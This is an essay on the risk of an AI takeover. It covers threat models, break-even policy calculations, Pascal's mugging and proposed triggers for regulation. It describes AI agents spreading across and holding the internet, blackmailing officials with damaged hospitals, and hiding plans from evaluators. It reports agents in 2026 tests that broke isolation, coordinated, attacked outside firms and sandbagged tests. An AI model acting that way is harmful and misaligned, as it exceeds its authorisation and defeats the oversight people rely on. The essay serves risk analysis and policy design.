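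The economics blog Noahpinion claims that AGI or even superintelligence is already here, yet "the world remains much the same". That is a fair objection to anyone who expected superintelligence to transform everything at once, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen next, because an acceleration would start inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill warn that companies might concentrate on automating AI research instead of selling products, in which case progress could speed up before most of the world noticed.

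### From ability to control

An AI system that was better than people at every kind of research would not automatically control anything. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to disaster into steps and argue that each needs its own evidence. Something harmful has to start, spread widely and defeat people's attempts to stop it, and people must then be unable to recover. Evidence that AI agents can break into a company supports only the beginning of this sequence. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate how likely any of it is.

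They also distinguish three outcomes that people often confuse. A lasting AI takeover would be a form of one of them, permanent disempowerment, and could happen without the other two.

| Outcome | What people lose | What a scenario has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible collapse | The ability to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, though some people may survive | Why survivors could never recover |
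| Permanent disempowerment | Any real influence over the future, though they may live comfortably | Why nobody could win that influence back |
| Extinction | Everyone's life | Why no group survived anywhere |

It is especially hard to explain how AI could cause human extinction, because people live in so many places and conditions. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the Breakthrough Journal writers criticised, examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. The researchers found no scenario in which AI would certainly kill everyone, but they could not rule extinction out. They concluded that to cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that goal, control important physical systems, get help from people or hide from them, and keep running without human maintenance.

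An AI takeover would not require everything that human extinction would. A system could seek control to protect some other goal, and could keep people alive to maintain its power stations and chip factories, perhaps until it had robots to replace them. RAND's doubts about extinction are therefore much weaker evidence against a takeover, but they do make it harder to believe in a scenario where AI kills everyone within weeks of becoming superintelligent.

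Researchers also disagree about how much power superintelligence would bring. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe fears that a superintelligence could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence, which might allow one country to dominate the rest. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such plans, even if a superintelligence had made them. A submarine can, for example, change its route or send out decoys. This disagreement is about countries using AI against each other, but an AI system acting for itself would face the same obstacles.

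People might also give an AI system power that it could not have seized. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of war and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Some countries might then let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, so it would not have to break into the systems that control them. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions.

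Faster progress makes each of these steps harder to prevent, because safeguards take time, as the Take-off scenario illustrated. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can monitor and interrupt. They admit that there is no common unit for measuring both, and that a widening gap is not always dangerous. For example, a bank may still be safe if its AI system improves every month but can only read documents.

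### Taking over the internet

Amodei has warned that AI agents might soon be able to take over the whole internet. To do that, the agents would have to get into an enormous number of computers and keep control of them while the owners tried to get them back.

Whether AI agents could keep the computers they capture depends on how fast they spread compared with how fast owners clean the computers. Suppose that, at the start, the agents use each captured computer to capture three more before its owner cleans it. Their share grows until they hold about two thirds of the vulnerable computers. By then, two of every three attempts reach a computer they already hold, so gains only match losses. If owners then learned to clean their computers four times as fast, each captured computer would lead to at most 0.75 new ones, and the number the agents control would shrink to zero.

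An ordinary computer worm keeps using the same weakness, so one repair can stop it. Capable AI agents might find new weaknesses as defenders fixed the old ones, and keep spreading for much longer. Defenders could also use AI to find the weaknesses first. The experts who call the internet too fragmented have a good argument against a takeover of the whole internet, because different networks use different software and some are not always connected.

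Even an attack that captured most of the world's computers would not give AI lasting control of governments. Owners could unplug their machines and rebuild them, though hospitals and banks might be out of action for weeks. AI agents would come closer to a takeover if they could use that damage as a threat, for instance by offering to restore hospitals if officials let the agents keep running. Their control would last only as long as rebuilding was impossible or cost more than people would pay. A country with offline copies of its essential records would be much harder to blackmail.

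### What the 2026 incidents show

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are the best available evidence of how AI agents behave when they get access to real systems. METR's investigators reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack a real company. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

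It is now very hard to argue that AI agents would not take serious unauthorised action outside their tests, or that they would not cooperate with each other on a large scale. A sceptic could reasonably have argued either point before these events.

The incidents also show that companies can be slow to understand what their systems have done. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A week may be enough to deal with a break-in, but it could be most of the time available in a sudden takeover.

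The evidence for a takeover is much weaker. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their test would be scored, a very limited aim. OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what had happened. In September it also stopped a training run after another agent got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Agents did not keep control in any of these cases after people identified them and tried to stop them.

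It is harder to say what the incidents imply about stronger systems. MIRI could argue that agents planning a takeover would avoid attracting attention this way, so the incidents reveal only the careless ones. That is possible, but the same argument would also explain a complete absence of incidents, so it cannot count as evidence for hidden plans. A better test would be whether agents keep trying to retain access when this no longer helps with their task. Anthropic says that AI capable of fully building its own successors might increase the risk of losing control, which would make such tests more important inside companies than after release.

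### Losing control gradually

People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion or an attack. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. In Sienicki and Sienicki's description, people first transfer important decisions to AI, then their real influence declines, and finally they lose any realistic way to recover it.

A benefits office could go through the first two stages in a few years. At first, officials check every decision the AI system drafts. The system makes fewer mistakes than they do, so they begin to check only one in ten, then one in a hundred. Experienced staff retire, and nobody trains replacements to decide cases without the system. After a decade, the minister still has the legal authority to order the office to switch it off, but doing so would now leave thousands of people unpaid.

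This route does not depend on r, because AI that improves slowly can still replace people once it is cheap and reliable enough. The system in the benefits office has no hidden goals and never resists anyone. Competition could also push firms to replace people with AI. If a company that lets AI set its prices and choose its suppliers earns more than one that waits for managers, the slower company may have to do the same or close. If people adopt new technology slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, that would delay gradual disempowerment but not necessarily stop it.

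However, handing over decisions is not enough to make people powerless forever. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may still be able to overrule a system, switch to another supplier, or change the arrangement through their institutions. For example, a parliament could require the benefits office to keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a month. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain why voters and governments would fail to take such steps over many years, even as the problem became visible, which may be as difficult as explaining how an AI system could defeat an army.

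Gradual dependence could also end in a sudden takeover. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, officials come to rely on AI advice well before the systems turn against them. That reliance could also develop much more slowly. If AI ran power grids, banks and weapons factories after 20 years of steady adoption, a system with hostile goals would have access that today's systems lack. It might need only a few days to take control, even if AI research had never accelerated.

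## How to choose policies when the probability is unknown

A government without a reliable probability for an AI takeover can make two opposite mistakes. It can act on a scenario that would never have happened, for example by halting large training runs for ten years when AI progress was about to level off. Patients would then wait longer for drugs that AI could have helped to discover, with no gain in safety. The government can also dismiss a scenario that does happen, and then have no power to inspect AI companies and no plan for disconnecting their systems.

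Officials may never find out whether a restriction was needed. If they halt training and no takeover follows, supporters and critics can still disagree about whether the halt prevented one, because the outcome fits both views. A takeover that officials failed to prevent would be obvious, but by then it might be too late to correct the mistake.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. According to the report, the evidence is slow to emerge because companies keep much of what they know private, tests before release do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, and some models can tell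 a test from real use.

They make no policy recommendations. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control permanently. The attack on Hugging Face about seven months later gave officials a reason to recheck that judgement, though it did not disprove it, since OpenAI contained its agents.

### A break-even calculation

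Officials can sometimes choose a policy without knowing the exact probability of a takeover, because they only need to know whether it is high enough for the policy to pay for itself. Suppose a policy costs $50 billion and would cut the risk of takeover by a tenth, from 10 percent to 9 percent, for example. If officials put the loss from a takeover at $100 trillion, roughly the world's economic output for a year, the policy pays for itself when the risk is above 0.5 percent.

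If the risk without the policy is p, the expected benefit is 0.1 × p × $100 trillion. This is $50 billion when p is 0.5 percent, so the policy is worth its cost if the risk is higher than that. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 would be just below this threshold, while the AI experts' 3 percent would be six times the threshold. Officials who were sure the risk was at least 3 percent would not need to know whether it was 3 or 30 percent to make the decision.

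The result depends just as much on how well the policy works.

| Effect of the $50 billion policy (illustration) | Risk above which it pays |
|---|---|
| Cuts the risk by half | 0.1% |
| Cuts the risk by a tenth | 0.5% |
| Cuts the risk by a hundredth | 5% |
| Equally likely to cut the risk by a tenth or raise it by a twentieth | 2% |

The last row covers the case where a policy backfires. For instance, a country might slow its own companies and let a less careful competitor abroad take the lead.

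In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) makes a more serious estimate for the United States. He starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers commonly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of national output every year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

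By comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output during the COVID-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He says in an article from his business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that people don't have to put the probability at 90 percent before they want to act.

His estimate is a strong argument that people don't need to be as pessimistic as MIRI to justify spending heavily on AI safety. It is less helpful for choosing which policies to fund. The $100,000 is the value of removing a 1 percent risk completely, so a program that removed a tenth of that risk would be worth $10,000 per person. Nobody has measured how much any proposed policy would reduce the risk of takeover.

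### Pascal's mugging

The $100 trillion loss in the illustration leaves out everyone who might live in the future. If officials add a trillion future people and value each life at $10 million, the loss rises to $10 million trillion, and the same policy is worth its cost if the risk is above 1 in 20 million. With 10,000 times as many future people, that threshold falls to 1 in 200 billion, so almost any probability above zero would justify the policy.

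The calculation can also justify the opposite policy. I. J. Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 million chance that humanity will die out for lack of such a machine. If a $50 billion subsidy for faster AI development would cut this risk by a tenth, the subsidy would also pay for itself. Once the loss is this large, the recommendation depends on guesses about tiny probabilities that nobody can check.

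Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Yudkowsky and Bostrom proposed it as a finite version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. In the thought experiment, a mugger threatens an astronomical harm unless the victim hands over some money. However little the victim believes the threat, the mugger can name a harm large enough to make paying seem rational. Critics say people who fear an AI takeover make the same kind of demand on governments.

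A common reply is that the probability of takeover is not tiny. Large stakes do not by themselves make a probability small, and Irving puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. That is well above the break-even level of 0.5 percent in the first illustration, which did not count any future generations.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, thinks this reply misses the point. He imagines that God will toss a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The risk of hell is 50 percent, but the offer is still a mugging because paying the stranger is extremely unlikely to change anything. A supporter of an AI policy therefore has to show that it has a reasonable chance of making a difference. Thornley thinks even individuals have such a chance,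 since most are only a few acquaintances away from the people who run governments and AI companies.

A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Thornley's post points out that the argument is often about what the world should do rather than what one person should do. That helps the case for government action, because a large country can change AI companies' behavior far more easily than one voter can. A commenter in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* raises the harder problem that work intended to prevent disaster also has some chance of causing it, and people in the field disagree about which measures would. Officials who count only the chance of success will overestimate a policy's value, as the last row of the table showed.

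People also reasonably act on quite small probabilities. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the risk of crossing a road once without looking at roughly 8 in a million. Someone who took that risk every day for 50 years would have about a 14 percent chance of being hit. Similarly, a government that dismissed each safety measure because its effect was tiny could reject a whole program that was worthwhile.

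Some philosophers would change the decision rule instead. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, examines stochastic dominance, a rule that ranks one option above another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. He shows that this rule supports most of the sensible conclusions of ordinary cost-benefit reasoning for people who are already very unsure how much value the world will contain. But it does not require them to accept an option whose advantage depends on sufficiently small chances of extreme results. Someone could therefore consistently pay to reduce a 3 percent risk and refuse the mugger. The rule gives ministers no simple cut-off, because which chances count as sufficiently small depends on how uncertain they already are.

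### What a needless restriction would cost

Sarma and colleagues examine the common claim that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. The argument for this claim is that if AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, the harm could be severe and its cause would be obvious. If the change comes only in 2050, governments will have paid too early for technical staff, tests and monitoring, but these are useful anyway.

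They then give the case against relying on this claim. Money spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present problems. Complicated rules are easier for large companies to follow than for new ones, and limits on open models could leave a few companies in control. Restrictions might also weaken defensive uses of AI or discourage useful research, and "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". Taken to extremes, the claim could justify almost any spending on safety, the same weakness that Pascal's mugging exposes.

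Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different measures. Hiring too many evaluators wastes some salaries, while a needless global halt could lead to deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a five-year halt delays medical advances that would have saved a million people a year, and that it cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk without a halt is p, the halt leads to 5 million deaths and prevents an expected 0.1 × p × 8 billion, so it breaks even when p is about 0.6 percent. A 40-year halt with the same effect on risk would break even at 5 percent. The length of a halt therefore matters a lot, and MIRI thinks that making superintelligence safe could take several generations.

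Under a halt or a strict limit on computing power, someone would also have to decide who may use the most powerful chips. An agency with that authority could favour established companies, and a government with the power to close any data centre could close one that its opponents use. An essay in New Humanist warns that frightened democracies may adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms, and that the damage may remain after the fear has faded. The essay calls for laws on superintelligence to be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. It notes that the European Union's AI Act requires periodic reviews but has no firm sunset clause, which would end the law on a set date unless legislators renewed it.

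### What waiting could cost

New Humanist also quotes Bengio's reason for acting early. People had decades to respond to climate change, he says, but "there's no guarantee" that they will have as long to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. An earlier edition of the international report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned that if AI abilities leapt suddenly, waiting could "make mitigation impossible".

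The value of waiting depends on how much officials would learn and how much protection they would lose. Suppose the risk addressed by the $50 billion policy in the earlier illustration is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.1 percent, and a year of research would show which. After its cost, the policy gains $150 billion if the risk is 2 percent and loses $40 billion if it is 0.1 percent, so acting now has an expected gain of $55 billion.

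Waiting a year and acting only if the risk turns out to be high has an expected gain of $75 billion if the policy still works as well. If the delay makes the policy a fifth less effective, the gain falls to $55 billion, which is no better than acting at once. Someone who expects a takeoff lasting a few months will think a year's delay would reduce the policy's effect by much more than a fifth, while someone who expects decades of gradual progress will expect almost no reduction. The calculation also assumes that the research succeeds. Irving expects the basic disagreements to outlast the time available, which would leave nothing to gain by waiting.

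Rendall and colleagues object to the argument that we should wait because nobody can properly conceive of a superintelligence. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Rendall and colleagues think it would be foolish to ignore the risk from superintelligence even if fears about it are probably unfounded. This is a good argument against doing nothing, but it gives no reason to prefer a ban to better monitoring. The writers in Breakthrough Journal expect the necessary measures to be "closer at hand and less sweeping" than either side in the debate supposes.

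Some early measures make later decisions easier. For example, a law that requires companies to report incidents reduces harm a little by itself and shows officials whether stronger rules are necessary. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends this general approach, called adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, say what they are unsure of, watch the results and revise their rules. This approach works only if the rules can change faster than the danger grows.

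### Which measures depend on the scenario

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how far they depend on when advanced AI will arrive. Technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, monitoring of trends and international forums are useful whether AI transforms the world in 2030, in 2050 or through methods nobody has invented yet. But strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI will come soon, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it won't. The researchers want officials to state their assumptions about timing openly and plan when to check them.

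Applying the same test to takeover means asking what each measure would achieve if no takeover were coming. The ratings below are judgements, not RAND's findings.

| Measure | Use if no takeover is coming | Dependence on the scenario | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which faults keep recurring | Low | Companies may report too little |
| Independent evaluation | Finds faults before customers do | Low | Models may behave better in tests than in use |
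| Cyber defence | Stops criminals and hostile states | Low | Tools that find security flaws also help attackers |
| Shutdown plans | Keep hospitals and banks working when an AI system fails | Low | A plan that nobody rehearses may not work |
| Strict limits on computing power | Save some electricity and slow the loss of jobs | High | Better methods need less computing power |
| Global halt | Gives society longer to adapt | Very high | Lost benefits, and secret projects |

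Only modest shutdown plans rank near the top. A hospital can practise working for a day without its AI systems, and an AI company can decide in advance which employee may disconnect a model. MIRI's "off switch" for all advanced AI development would go much further, and its value depends far more on how likely a takeover is.

Limits on computing power also become less effective as AI methods improve. Bengio and colleagues note that some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If training efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a developer could match today's best model in three years with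 one twenty-seventh of the computing power. A fixed limit would therefore help only temporarily, and officials would have to keep lowering it to get the same protection.

A measure can have a low rating for dependence and still fail to stop a takeover. If MIRI is right, a superintelligence would defeat ordinary cyber defences and conceal its plans from evaluators. Governments that adopted only the first four measures would be better prepared for accidents and weaker systems, but they would still be betting that they could strengthen their policies in time.

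### Triggers that both sides could accept

A trigger is an observable event, chosen in advance, that sets off a review or a stronger measure. Many AI companies already make such "if-then" commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that these differ in which risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. A company can also withdraw its commitment, as Anthropic did with its promise to halt, so triggers would be more dependable if they were written into law.

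The following four are proposals. Each depends on something that outsiders could check.

| Event | Agreed response | Why a sceptic could accept it | Why someone who fears takeover could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into an outside organisation | The company suspends that type of work until independent investigators report | It responds to actual harm | It covers models still in testing |
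| Agents keep control of a well-defended test network after defenders respond | The company may not connect the model to the internet until it passes a security audit | It requires a demonstrated ability | It applies before release |
| AI does more than half of a company's research and progress has been twice as fast for six months | Inspectors visit monthly, and legislators vote within 60 days on a slowdown | It requires measured acceleration, not a forecast | It could begin before an intelligence explosion is far advanced |
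| Independent audits find none of these events for two years | Special restrictions lapse unless legislators renew them | Emergency powers do not become permanent | It requires audits, not just an absence of news |

The Hugging Face attack would already have met the condition in the first row. Anthropic's own figures suggest that the third condition is not yet met at the company, but outsiders would need access to its records to confirm this.

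Sarma and colleagues want security measures planned around the shorter of the plausible timelines, since unused testing facilities would do far less harm than an unexpected dangerous ability. But they warn against automatic responses, partly because nobody can fully anticipate the circumstances that determine the right response. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were divided over red lines for similar reasons.

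A threshold based on test scores can quickly become outdated. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed FrontierMath among the tests on which leading models remained well below expert level. By September, Astra had scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest problems. Whether a model crosses a threshold can also depend on the software used to run the test. Astra would have fallen below a legal threshold of 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness but exceeded it with OpenAI's settings.

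A system can also cross a threshold by chance. Suppose a rule applies when a system succeeds in at least half of 20 attempts. A system whose true success rate is 40 percent would trigger the rule about a quarter of the time. With 200 attempts, that would fall to less than 1 percent, but the tests would take longer and cost more. More attempts would not help if the system deliberately did badly, which Bengio and colleagues say researchers have observed in experiments. A company might also avoid triggering the rule by never running the test, so the law would have to require testing at set intervals.

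Officials can partly make up for these faults by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A two-week suspension of one model does little harm if it proves needless, so a single worrying test could be enough to start it. Legislators could let the suspension expire automatically unless they voted to extend it, which would prevent endless reviews and a permanent emergency. A worldwide halt is much harder to fit into this approach, because sceptics would want strong evidence before accepting the losses it would cause, while MIRI expects a dangerous AI to hide that evidence until people can no longer stop it.
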